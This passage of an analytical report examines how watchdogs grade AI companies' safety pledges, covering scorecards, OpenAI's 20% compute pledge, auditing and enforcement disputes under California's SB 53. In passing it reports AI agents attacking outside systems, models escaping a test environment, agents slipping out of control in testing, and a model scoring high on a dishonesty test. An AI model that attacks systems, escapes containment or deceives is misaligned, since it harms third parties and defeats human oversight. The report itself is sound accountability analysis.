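How often two scorers would agree by chance depends on how often each said yes. If both said yes about 53% of the time, the share of yeses in the final scores, they would by chance both say yes in 28% of cases (0.53 × 0.53) and both say no in 22% (0.47 × 0.47), for a total agreement of about 50%.

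Kappa = (0.756 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) ≈ 0.51

A kappa of 0.51 means the scorers got about halfway from chance to perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues call their raw figure "substantial agreement", but 0.51 is only moderate on the scale researchers usually apply to kappa. The result does not depend heavily on how often we assume the scorers said yes. If both had initially said yes more often, 65% of the time, kappa would be about 0.46.

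The 117 disagreements come to about seven per company, and each is worth 3.3 points. If the researchers had settled them all by coin toss, a typical company's score would have moved four or five points up or down. The final scores are probably steadier than that, because four people discussing the evidence should do better than a coin. Even so, OpenAI's lead over Anthropic is a single indicator, which is too small a difference to be meaningful. The 70-point gap between OpenAI and Apple is far too large for scoring disputes to explain.

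The low agreement is mostly due to the pledges themselves. The researchers named the commitments' ambiguous wording, and uncertainty about how they applied to each company, as a core source of disagreement. About a quarter of the time, two careful people reading the same pledge and the same documents disagreed on whether the documents were good enough.

### Three other ways to grade a company

The Midas Project (2025) graded companies on one promise, the Seoul pledge to publish a safety framework, in its Seoul Commitment Tracker. After the deadline of 10 February 2025, it found that ten of the sixteen original signatories had not publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge. Six companies got an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technology, gives the breakdown as six companies that fully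 met the commitments, four that partly met them and six that fell short.

This tracker is closer to what most people would want, since it checks whether companies did a particular thing by a particular date. It still required considerable judgment. Meta had published a framework, so it appears on METR's list of companies that have one, but The Midas Project also judged the frameworks' contents and counted Meta among the ten companies that fell short. The Midas Project found the risk thresholds vague at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft. By its standard, then, a company could fully meet the commitments with thresholds that were hard to apply.

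SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, focused more on the quality of the promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

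The researchers acknowledge that those scores are low partly because they compare AI companies with industries that have managed serious risks for decades. They therefore also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best practice among the other companies on every criterion. The result was 54%, three times the median, so companies could improve a lot by adopting practices already in use. The gap was widest in governance. Anthropic scored 75% for having a senior executive in charge of risk, while the median company scored zero. Seven of the twelve companies also scored zero on internal audit.

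Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Stelling and colleagues also found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, which makes it hard to tell whether a company kept its word. They concluded that the frameworks are better at helping companies improve their own risk management than at helping outsiders hold companies to account.

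The study covers only what companies wrote, so a company could raise its score by promising more and then ignoring the promise. A company that dropped a pledge because it no longer expected to keep it would lose marks, even though it had been honest. Someone checking for broken promises and someone checking for strong ones could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same revised framework from 2025 or 2026.

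The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is much broader. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and arranged it under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded each company in the areas they knew about, weighing the indicators within each area as they liked, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

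The institute accepted press reports and sent the companies a survey, which five of the nine answered. A company therefore has less control over its grade than it had over its score from Wang and colleagues. For example, the reviewers failed xAI on current harms partly because of reports that people had used its chatbot Grok to make sexual images of minors, a detail no company would put in its own documentation. But the institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how often the reviewers agreed.

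Only a few of the 37 indicators are about pledges. Still, the reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development near stated danger levels, and Axios based the headline of *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) on this conclusion. The reviewers also gave companies without a safety framework some credit for signing safety commitments. Two of those companies, Mistral and Z.ai (which signed as Zhipu AI), had missed the Seoul deadline and still had no framework. It seems odd to give a company any credit for signing a promise it later broke.

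| What the graders asked | Companies | Criteria | Evidence | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there public evidence that the company did what it promised the White House? | 16 | 30 yes-or-no indicators | Company documents to December 2024 | OpenAI, 83% | Apple, 13% |
| Did the company keep its Seoul promise? | 16 | The parts of the promise | Follow-through as of February 2025 | Anthropic, B- | Six companies, F |
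| How good is the company's safety framework? | 12 | 65 weighted criteria | The frameworks, 2025 | Anthropic, 34% | Cohere, 8% |
| How responsibly does the company develop AI? | 9 | 37 indicators, no fixed weights | Public sources and a survey to June 2026 | Anthropic, C+ | Mistral, F |

### Where the rankings agree

Anthropic came first in three of these four comparisons and missed first place in the other by one indicator. Four companies appear in both the White House scores and the 2026 index, and they rank in nearly the same order. Google is third and Meta fourth in both, while OpenAI and Anthropic swap the top two places. With only four companies, though, two random orderings would match at least this closely about one time in six.

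The graders also share some of their evidence. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks, and the evidence behind them, from SaferAI, although the institute's own reviewers did the grading. All four groups rely heavily on what companies publish. A company that writes long, detailed policies tends to do well with all of them, and the institute admits that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice. The agreement is therefore fairly good evidence of which companies disclose most, but weaker evidence of which are safest.

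The grades are not comparable, and each is useful only alongside the question its graders asked. Anthropic got 80%, a B-, 34% and a C+, and none of these is a mistake. A journalist could correctly report in 2025 that Anthropic had met four-fifths of the indicators for its White House commitments, or that its safety framework had scored about a third of the available marks. Raters of companies' environmental and social records disagree in much the same way.

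Grades are also hard to compare over time if the questions change. For the 2026 index, the fourth edition, the Future of Life Institute kept 35 indicators from the previous edition and added two, one on major safety incidents and one on military use of AI. The panel also gained a member. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C in that edition, with a score of 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. The new questions alone could easily have made that difference, so the lower grade does not show that OpenAI became less careful. The index's results also list OpenAI's grade as a C+ in one place.

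### Graders with a cause

Most of the people who grade AI companies also want them to change. The Midas Project describes itself as a watchdog that advocates responsible development. At SaferAI, Siméon Campos is an author of the scoring study and the lead author of the risk management proposal on which its criteria are based, so the group measured companies against its own idea of good practice. When the 2026 index came out, the Future of Life Institute's chair, Max Tegmark, said that AI companies "are sprinting toward a cliff", as Axios reported. One of the seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, and the index includes an indicator on how companies engage with regulation.

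People who volunteer to read twelve safety frameworks usually have strong views about AI safety. Those views don't make their grades wrong, but they can influence the choice of criteria, and in the index they clearly did. One indicator records whether a company answered the institute's survey. Another records whether it endorsed the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, a call organized by the institute to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A company could reasonably reject that statement and still keep every promise it had made.

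The effect on the results is probably small, because those are two of the ten indicators in one of the six areas. If reviewers weighted all ten equally, moving from an F to an A on both would add about 0.13 to a company's overall score, on a scale where an A is 4.0. The top four companies are at least 0.27 apart, so their order would stay the same. Fifth place could change, because Z.ai answered the survey and scored 0.88, while Alibaba Cloud did not answer and scored 0.87.

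The White House scores offer a partial check. Wang and colleagues are academics who drew their indicators from the text the companies had signed, so they had less room to add causes of their own. They ranked the same four companies in almost the same order. They want companies to disclose more, and their scorecard measures disclosure, but outsiders could measure little else in the commitments.

### How long scorecards last

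The White House scores cover nothing after 2024. Over the next two years, the companies released several generations of models and rewrote most of the policies that had earned them points.

Zach Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch, an attempt at a more permanent scorecard, in April 2024. He had collected actions that AI companies could take to improve safety, and he graded some of the leading companies on them. In *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, Stein-Perlman (2024) described the project as "unincorporated, unfunded" and "just me". He later rebuilt the scorecard from scratch.

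Stein-Perlman wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and mostly saw the site as a collection of information. He kept the numbers because he thought they conveyed a lot and knew of no better substitute. One reader replied that it was silly to give scores based on guesswork and asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. That's a good question for most of these scorecards. The White House scores at least have a literal meaning, since 50% means that the researchers gave a company fifteen points out of thirty.

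The last update to AI Lab Watch was on 15 September 2025, less than seventeen months after its launch, according to the Future of Life Institute. Stein-Perlman's other tracking site, AI Safety Claims, had stopped two weeks earlier. It may be surprising that the work lasted as long as it did, since one unpaid person was doing what several organizations now do with staff.

The Seoul tracker's best-known results are also old. The Midas Project announced them on 19 February 2025, the week after the deadline, and they cover the sixteen original signatories. The finding that only six of the sixteen kept the Seoul promise measures whether companies were on time, not what they have published since. By December 2025, ten had published frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

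Scorecards run by organizations have been better maintained. An organization can replace a researcher who leaves and ask the same questions again. The Future of Life Institute publishes its index twice a year, and SaferAI updated its ratings of safety frameworks in July 2026. Outside AI safety, Ranking Digital Rights has scored technology and telecommunications companies on users' rights since 2015, as Wang and colleagues note.

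When a tracker stops, others may keep using its data. The 2026 index still draws on AI Lab Watch's record of each company's published safety research. The institute had to add research published after Stein-Perlman's last update and cover the companies that AI Lab Watch had never included.

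## Which AI safety pledges can outsiders check?

Even a well-staffed scorecard can only grade what its makers can see, and for some pledges they can see almost nothing. Whether outsiders can check a pledge depends on what evidence would show whether the company kept it, and who holds that evidence. It might be a public web page, or an internal record such as a test log, a budget or the minutes of a meeting.

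On that basis, AI safety pledges fall into roughly five kinds. The table gives a real example of each kind and shows what four sorts of people could find out about it. The regulator in the last column is a hypothetical official with legal power to demand a company's records.

| Pledge | Member of the public | Outside tester with access | Employee | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish by a date: "a safety framework focused on severe risks" (Seoul) | Whether and when it appeared | Little more | Whether staff follow it | Whether the company's statements about it are true |
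| Follow a process: "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems" (White House) | Whether the company says it did so | What they tested themselves, and when | Whether managers cut the tests short | Dates and results |
| Spend resources: "20% of the compute we've secured to date" (OpenAI) | Only what the company says | Nothing, unless they can inspect usage records | Their own team's share, but rarely the total | The total and the share, if someone has defined both |
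| Act at a danger level: "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" (Seoul) | Only what the company announces | Some of what the model can do | What the tests found and who made the decision | The results and the decision, though the threshold may still be vague |
| Keep something secure: an "insider threat detection program" for model weights (White House) | Failures that become public | Weaknesses they manage to find | Whether daily practice matches the policy | Whether the controls exist and work under inspection |

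The public sees nearly as much as everyone else only when the promise is to publish something. If a company promises to test models before release, its report shows that it claims to have run the tests. An outside tester knows more, including which version of the model the company supplied and how long the testing lasted, but may never learn what the company did with the results.

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) collected 449 outside evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 and identified 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those findings (86%), it found no public response in which the company credited the finding and described a specific, proportionate fix. Companies may have fixed some of the problems without saying so, so the figure, like the low scores for weight security, measures what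 outsiders can see.

Employees can often see whether a company rushed or skipped a step, even if its published test reports leave that out. In September 2026 the New York Times reported on internal OpenAI emails. According to Duball's summary, executives called for faster model testing in the emails, and the testing then went ahead without adequate security checks.

Security pledges are also hard to check because success and undetected failure look the same to outsiders. A tester who breaks in shows that the protection is weak, but one who fails may have lacked time or skill. The public learns of a theft only if the company, the thief or a journalist reveals it.

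### OpenAI's 20% of computing power

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to solve the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people within four years. The company promised the work a fifth of its computing power. This pledge looks unusually precise because it contains a number.

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) is more precise about how much compute it pledges than about who would get it. It opens by introducing the team and dedicating the 20% "to this effort". Further down, it promises a fifth of the compute "secured to date", spread over four years, to the problem of aligning superintelligence, and adds that OpenAI expects "many teams to contribute". A reader could therefore think that the team would get all of the compute or share it with other teams.

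The phrase "secured to date" limits the pledge to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, but the company didn't say how much that was or whether it included chips on order. It also didn't give a schedule. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites one person familiar with the team, who said the team never learned whether it would get 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth.

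The differences are large. Suppose OpenAI had secured 10,000 chips. At 20% each year, alignment research would get 2,000 chips for four years, or 8,000 chip-years. At 5% each year, it would get 500 chips, or 2,000 chip-years. At 1% for three years and 17% in the last, it would also get 2,000 chip-years, but researchers would have to wait until July 2026 for most of them.

By May 2024, OpenAI had disbanded the team. About half a dozen people familiar with its work told Kahn that it had never received anything close to 20% of the compute secured as of July 2023. It got a much smaller amount in the company's quarterly budget, and executives routinely turned down its requests for more. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote publicly after resigning that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

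Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their OpenAI shares. OpenAI had required departing employees to sign agreements that let it take back their vested equity if they criticized the company. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he hadn't known about the provision, OpenAI had never used it, and the company was changing its paperwork. Even so, the people who knew most about the pledge had a strong financial reason not to talk about it.

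In July 2024, five US senators asked OpenAI whether it planned to honour the commitment, in a letter published by the office of Senator Schatz (2024). They described the commitment as 20% of OpenAI's "computing resources", leaving out "secured to date", and asked for the actual percentage only if OpenAI did not plan to honour it. OpenAI said it would keep the promise, so it didn't have to give a number. According to NDTV, its letter to the senators promised 20% for safety-related research over multiple years. OpenAI also told them that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company.

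Altman gave a similar account in a post quoted by LatestLY, describing the pledge as "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company". The original announcement partly supports this, since it mentions many teams. But it also says the Superalignment team's work was in addition to OpenAI's existing work on the safety of products like ChatGPT and on risks such as misuse and bias. "Safety efforts" could include all of that, so under the 2024 version OpenAI can count work that the 2023 version treated as separate.

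Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz gave a more specific estimate in their April 2026 New Yorker profile of Altman, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*. Four people who had worked on or closely with the team said it got between 1% and 2% of the company's compute, and one researcher said most of that was on the oldest cluster with the worst chips. The researchers believed OpenAI reserved better hardware for making money, which OpenAI disputes. Leike reportedly complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, who replied that the commitment had never been realistic.

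These accounts are fairly strong evidence that the team did not get 20%, since several insiders agreed and one of the team's leaders complained publicly about a shortage. But they don't show whether OpenAI broke the pledge as written. The four years end in July 2027, and under the schedule that leaves most of the compute for the last year, a share of 1% or 2% would have been on track. The pledge's wording permits that schedule, although it would be a strange way to run an urgent research programme.

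OpenAI may also find the literal promise easy to meet. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (2026) notes that the company has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to infrastructure, so a fifth of the compute it had in July 2023 is probably a small part of what it has now. If OpenAI counts monitoring its own models as a safety effort, it could probably exceed that fifth without giving alignment researchers any more chips.

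Outsiders couldn't measure any of this because they didn't have the total or a record of how OpenAI used it, and nobody had defined what counted. Employees could see their own team's budget but not necessarily other teams' budgets. An accountant with the usage logs and an agreed definition could probably have measured it in a few weeks.

### Promises that depend on a danger level

Conditional pledges, such as the Seoul promise to hold back a model if safeguards can't contain its risks, are even harder to check. The company sets the threshold, runs the test, interprets the result and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. There is also no agreed unit for "intolerable risk", whereas an accountant could count chips without relying on the company to define them.

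Suppose a company trains a new model and releases it on schedule. The model may have been well below the threshold, or above it with adequate safeguards. The company may also have run a weak test that missed the danger, or seen the danger and released the model anyway, which would break the promise. Outsiders can't tell these four cases apart, so anyone who marks the pledge "kept" because nothing happened is guessing, and "no known trigger" would be a more accurate label.

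Outside testers can show that a model is capable of something dangerous by getting it to do it. A failed attempt is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because a better prompt or more training might still bring it out.

The wording of safety frameworks often makes them harder to check. Stelling and colleagues found thresholds that depend on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable definitions, and frameworks that don't make clear who makes the final decision or who can veto it. Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company exceeding its own threshold.

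They recommend pairing a measurable sign of danger with a measurable level of protection. For example, a company could promise that once a model solves a given share of problems on a hacking test, the company will release it only if its safeguards block a given share of harmful requests. Outsiders would still need the results, but they could tell in advance which results would break the promise. The company might choose a test that is too easy or too hard, but critics could point to the test.

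An incident can give outsiders a rare look at whether a model has reached a threshold. After OpenAI models attacked outside systems in July 2026, experts argued that the models had crossed the company's critical level. US Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI for logs of the incidents in a letter on 10 August. Unlike a subpoena, the letter didn't oblige the company to hand anything over. OpenAI replied three weeks later, and Casar (2026) called the response insufficient because it didn't include the logs, though it did reveal significant security errors. The logs might not have settled whether the models had crossed the threshold, but they would have given outsiders better evidence than the company's own account.

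### What companies have reason to withhold

Some of this secrecy is sensible. A detailed description of how a company detects insider threats would help an insider avoid detection. Publishing the questions in a test of biological knowledge could help someone with bad intentions, and it would ruin the test if later models trained on the answers. Competitors could use figures on computing power to estimate how large the next model is likely to be. Wang and colleagues add that companies may not be free to publish information they have shared with governments or with each other.

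These companies chose to make their promises in public and gained some trust, and possibly some freedom from regulation, so it seems reasonable to expect them to disclose some evidence in return. Secrecy also protects careless companies as much as careful ones. Wang and colleagues recommend that each commitment specify in advance what evidence would show that a company had met it, and suggest that companies report, six months after signing, what they have done. For the first White House signatories, such reports would have been due in January 2024.

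Security is a good reason to withhold details, but a much weaker reason to withhold everything. For example, a company can say that it has an insider threat programme and name the firm that last tested it without revealing much that would help a thief.

*‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported in August that the White House planned to show its framework for vetting frontier models only to a select group of companies. The test results may well be sensitive, but if the framework is also secret, outsiders can't tell what participating companies have agreed to do or whether they did it. The advocacy group ARI asked the government in its September letter to develop the framework in the open.

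Financial auditors examine a company's records and publish an opinion without releasing every invoice. An accountant could have checked OpenAI's 20% pledge the same way, by comparing usage logs with the July 2023 compute total and publishing the percentage but not the number of chips.

Companies could also give a regulator the full document and the public a shorter one. California's SB 53 lets developers black out trade secrets and security details in the documents it requires, but they must generally describe what they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. A company could also wait to publish test results until it has fixed the weaknesses they describe, since the results are usually less sensitive by then. In the meantime, it could publish a hash of the results so an investigator could later confirm that nobody had rewritten them.

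With all of these compromises, the public has to trust someone else's reading of the evidence. This works reasonably well for company accounts because auditors follow common standards and can be sued or lose their licences. But there is no agreed definition yet of what it means for an AI company's controls to "work", so two honest auditors could reach different conclusions about the same company. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that there is a giant loophole in the independent assessments promised at the White House, and asks who audits the auditors. Desai's company sells accredited AI assurance services and would probably gain from stricter rules about who may do the work. The question is still fair, especially when the company under audit chooses and pays the auditor.

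### What the new audits will make public

The auditors promised in the September 2026 accord may see records that have never been available for any scorecard. But their reports go to the company's board, and none of the terms reported so far requires a company to publish the auditor's conclusion or the evidence behind it. (*AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Trump published the accord under another name, "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence".)

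The December deadlines give outsiders a little more to check, namely whether the companies announced their plans for technical controls on time. Hiring the auditor, which Stan put at the centre of the agreement, is harder to check. If a company names the firm and describes its task, outsiders can confirm the hire and look for conflicts of interest, but if it says only that it has hired someone, they have to take its word.

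State law is stronger on access but may not give the public much more to read. California requires large developers to publish a summary, for each new frontier model, of their catastrophic risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It doesn't require an audit. It protects some employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, but an employee who knew only that a research team was short of chips might not be protected.

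The Illinois audits will be compulsory, but their usefulness to a tracker will depend on what each published conclusion covers. A list of the promises the auditor checked, with the failures marked, would be much more useful than a statement that the company generally followed its framework, which would be hard to match to any particular promise. The list would not have to reveal how the company protects its weights.

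## What happens after a watchdog reports a broken AI pledge?

In the best-documented cases of 2025 and 2026, companies accused of breaking a safety pledge mostly replied that they had kept it. Google published a missing report about three weeks late, but OpenAI and xAI argued that their promises were narrower than their critics thought. California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI, but cyberattacks by the company's models prompted the suit, and watchdog complaints seem to have played little part.

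### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the document SB 53 requires of it. It commits OpenAI to assessing each new model in four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The model gets a risk tier from one to three in each category, and each tier has its own safeguards.

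*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reported on 14 September that The Midas Project had looked for those tiers and found none. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Each model should have had a tier in each of four categories, making twelve in total. The system cards, the safety reports OpenAI publishes with its models, had no sections for the four categories and didn't mention tiers. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times.

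The evidence that OpenAI omitted the tiers is strong, since anyone can search three public documents for the word "tier". But this search can't rule out that OpenAI assigned the tiers privately. In that case, OpenAI carried out the assessments and failed only to publish them. That would still be a problem because, according to Fortune, OpenAI committed to publishing the assessments.

OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it complied with SB 53. It said its Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to severe risks, and that the newer *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how its practices fit particular regulations. OpenAI had described the two documents in almost the same words in May, before the accusation, on the newer framework's web page. But it didn't address the tiers in its reply. OpenAI can treat the Preparedness Framework as its foundation and still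 be bound by what it promised the public in the newer document.

How much the public lost depends on the category. It lost little on cyber offence, because OpenAI had assessed Astra under its Preparedness Framework and announced that Astra had reached the critical level. The Midas Project says the framework contains no equivalent assessment for loss of control. There is probably no substitute for the manipulation tier either, since OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in 2025. The missing loss-of-control assessment is the hardest to excuse, because OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment only two months before the accusation.

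The law caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so the three alleged violations could cost OpenAI at most $3 million. Even if a court counted every missing tier separately, the maximum would be $12 million.

### An earlier dispute over one sentence

The Midas Project had already accused OpenAI of breaking the same law in February, about six weeks after it took effect. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Altman said was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework. According to The Midas Project, that rating required OpenAI to add safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

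OpenAI defended itself by calling the framework's wording "ambiguous", according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The company said it had meant to require the extra safeguards only when a model combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy, and said it had explained this interpretation in the model's safety report.

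OpenAI weakened this defence by also saying that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It relied instead on substitute tests and the judgment of its own experts. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified unclear rules before the release.

Nathan Calvin of Encode read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. Mowshowitz and Adler reached the same conclusion, according to The Midas Project. All three often criticize OpenAI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three neutral readers would be. The safety report is more awkward for OpenAI, which wrote in the introduction that it was activating the safeguards associated with the rating, but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

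OpenAI put its clarification in the report on one model and seems not to have changed the framework. In September, OpenAI still linked to the April 2025 version as current, so the sentence it had called ambiguous remained in force seven months after the dispute.

A spokesperson for the attorney general told Nolan that the office was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. The office has not announced any finding on GPT-5.3-Codex, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials examined the complaint and rejected it, are still working on it, or never looked at it.

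### What California's attorney general did

By September, California Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened a formal investigation into a different matter, the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena at the end of that month, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Bonta's office said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law, which could include SB 53.

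On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. The complaint opens with the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. These grounds suggest that the state was not responding to The Midas Project's September complaint, despite the timing.

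Broken promises are still central to the case. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested dangerous models under strict control but "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If a court accepts that such assurances can be deceptive under ordinary business law, the state could use the same argument against companies that break pledges SB 53 doesn't cover.

California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). It also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The state would have to prove 400 violations against a single defendant to match one maximum penalty under SB 53, so the court order and giving up profits probably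 matter more.

During the investigation, OpenAI also told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, according to the complaint. No watchdog had been able to get this information. Yet Bonta says the company answered the subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. It also points to a technical report, a separate independent report and a new process for disclosing incidents. This response was far fuller than the one it gave The Midas Project, but it followed an attack with an identifiable victim.

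### Google's late model card

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is the clearest example of a correction. Google released the model on 25 March 2025 without a model card, its usual report on a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Google had signed the White House commitments, which call for such reports. TechCrunch reported the omission on 3 April in *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports*. Google executive Tulsee Doshi told the site that the release was "experimental" and that the company would publish a card when the model became generally available.

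People outside Google were already using the model, so the label was a poor reason to wait. Google published a model card in mid-April, about three weeks after the release and well before general availability in June. This was sooner than it had said it would. Press attention may have helped, but Google could have had other reasons for changing its schedule. Outside experts told TechCrunch that the first card was sparse. In August, TIME reported that sixty British lawmakers had accused Google of breaking its Seoul pledge over the release. Google said it was honouring its commitments.

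A tracker that recorded only whether Google published a card would mark this promise as kept. It would not show that the card came out three weeks after the public got the model, and the card would have been most useful during those weeks.

A similar dispute followed in February 2026, after SB 53 took effect. Google updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, which then scored 84.6% on the ARC-AGI-2 reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's safety framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. When The Midas Project asked where the new evaluations were, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older model and that the existing evaluations applied. When asked again, Google said it had done additional tests.

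A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project inferred that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. The jump in the score makes that plausible, but Google's statements don't confirm it.

### A promise with a number in it

xAI made a promise in August 2025 that seemed to leave no room for interpretation. If a model lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty, xAI would not deploy it. One week later, by The Midas Project's account, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI explained that the threshold did not apply because the model was for coding.

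The numerical limit helped because 71.9% was clearly above 50%, so the dispute was about which models the promise covered. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. The company may have made its model more honest to meet the limit or tuned it to pass this one test, but the score doesn't show which.

### OpenAI's deal with the state

OpenAI did keep one promise it had made directly to a government. After a year-and-a-half investigation, California Attorney General Bonta let the company restructure in October 2025 in return for concessions. He said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) that these would ensure "safety will be prioritized". A much more specific term required the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation to add, within a year, a director who did not also sit on the for-profit company's board.

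The Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on 9 September 2026. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics of the restructuring published about a year after the agreement, concedes that this met the requirement. It calls the appointment "last minute", although the deadline was more than six weeks away. Its stronger criticism is that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sit on both boards. It concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent".

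The safety grade is harsher and less reliable. In the summary, the critics write that OpenAI has dissolved four internal safety teams since it restructured. But in the details, they date the same four closures over about two years, starting with Superalignment, which OpenAI disbanded in May 2024, well before the agreement. The agreement does require the Foundation to give its Safety and Security Committee enough staff and resources. The critics doubt that it has, but the public has no staffing figures or budget to check. As with the 20% compute pledge, outsiders could check the deadline but not the resources.

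### Did a legal duty change the response?

| Case | Legal duty? | Company's response | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro card, March 2025 | No | Called the release experimental | Card published about three weeks late |
| Grok Code Fast 1, August 2025 | No | Said the limit did not cover coding models | A later model scored just under the limit |
| GPT-5.3-Codex safeguards, February 2026 | SB 53 | Called its own wording ambiguous | No announced finding |
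| Gemini 3 Deep Think tests, February 2026 | SB 53 | Said existing tests applied, then cited more | Card for a newer model a week later |
| OpenAI's risk tiers, September 2026 | SB 53 | Said it complied | No announced finding |
| OpenAI Foundation director, due October 2026 | Agreement with California | Appointed one | Kept before the deadline |

SB 53 made little visible difference to what companies said when accused of breaking a promise. Before and after the law took effect, they defended themselves by reinterpreting what they had promised. The law may even have made companies less likely to admit mistakes, since an admission could give the state evidence of a violation. Before 2026, Google could publish a model card late without that risk.

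The law had a clearer effect on what companies write. Shortly before it took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. The Midas Project says that document is much thinner than Anthropic's voluntary policy and has risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. OpenAI also wrote a separate document for regulators, and says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law. A company that divides its promises this way can argue that the more demanding ones are not legally binding. The case of the missing tiers suggests that this doesn't always protect the company, because the company can fail to follow the legal document too.

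The law also did not cover the most serious incident, the Hugging Face attack. California said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state in August to strengthen it (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Its proposals included shutdown controls and independent audits, either of which OpenAI could have adopted without a new law.

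It is still early to judge enforcement. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) lists several choices California faces as it implements SB 53, including how detailed safety frameworks should be. Investigations can take a long time, as the one into OpenAI's restructuring did. But the state can move quickly when the harm is obvious, and it sued over the Hugging Face attack within four months of the attack becoming public. In early December, the September complaint about the tiers was less than three months old, and the February complaint had gone ten months without an announced result.

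The agreement on the board worked better, perhaps because it named one action, one deadline and an official who was waiting for it. But appointing a director is much easier than delaying a model, so the comparison can't show how much the legal duty contributed.

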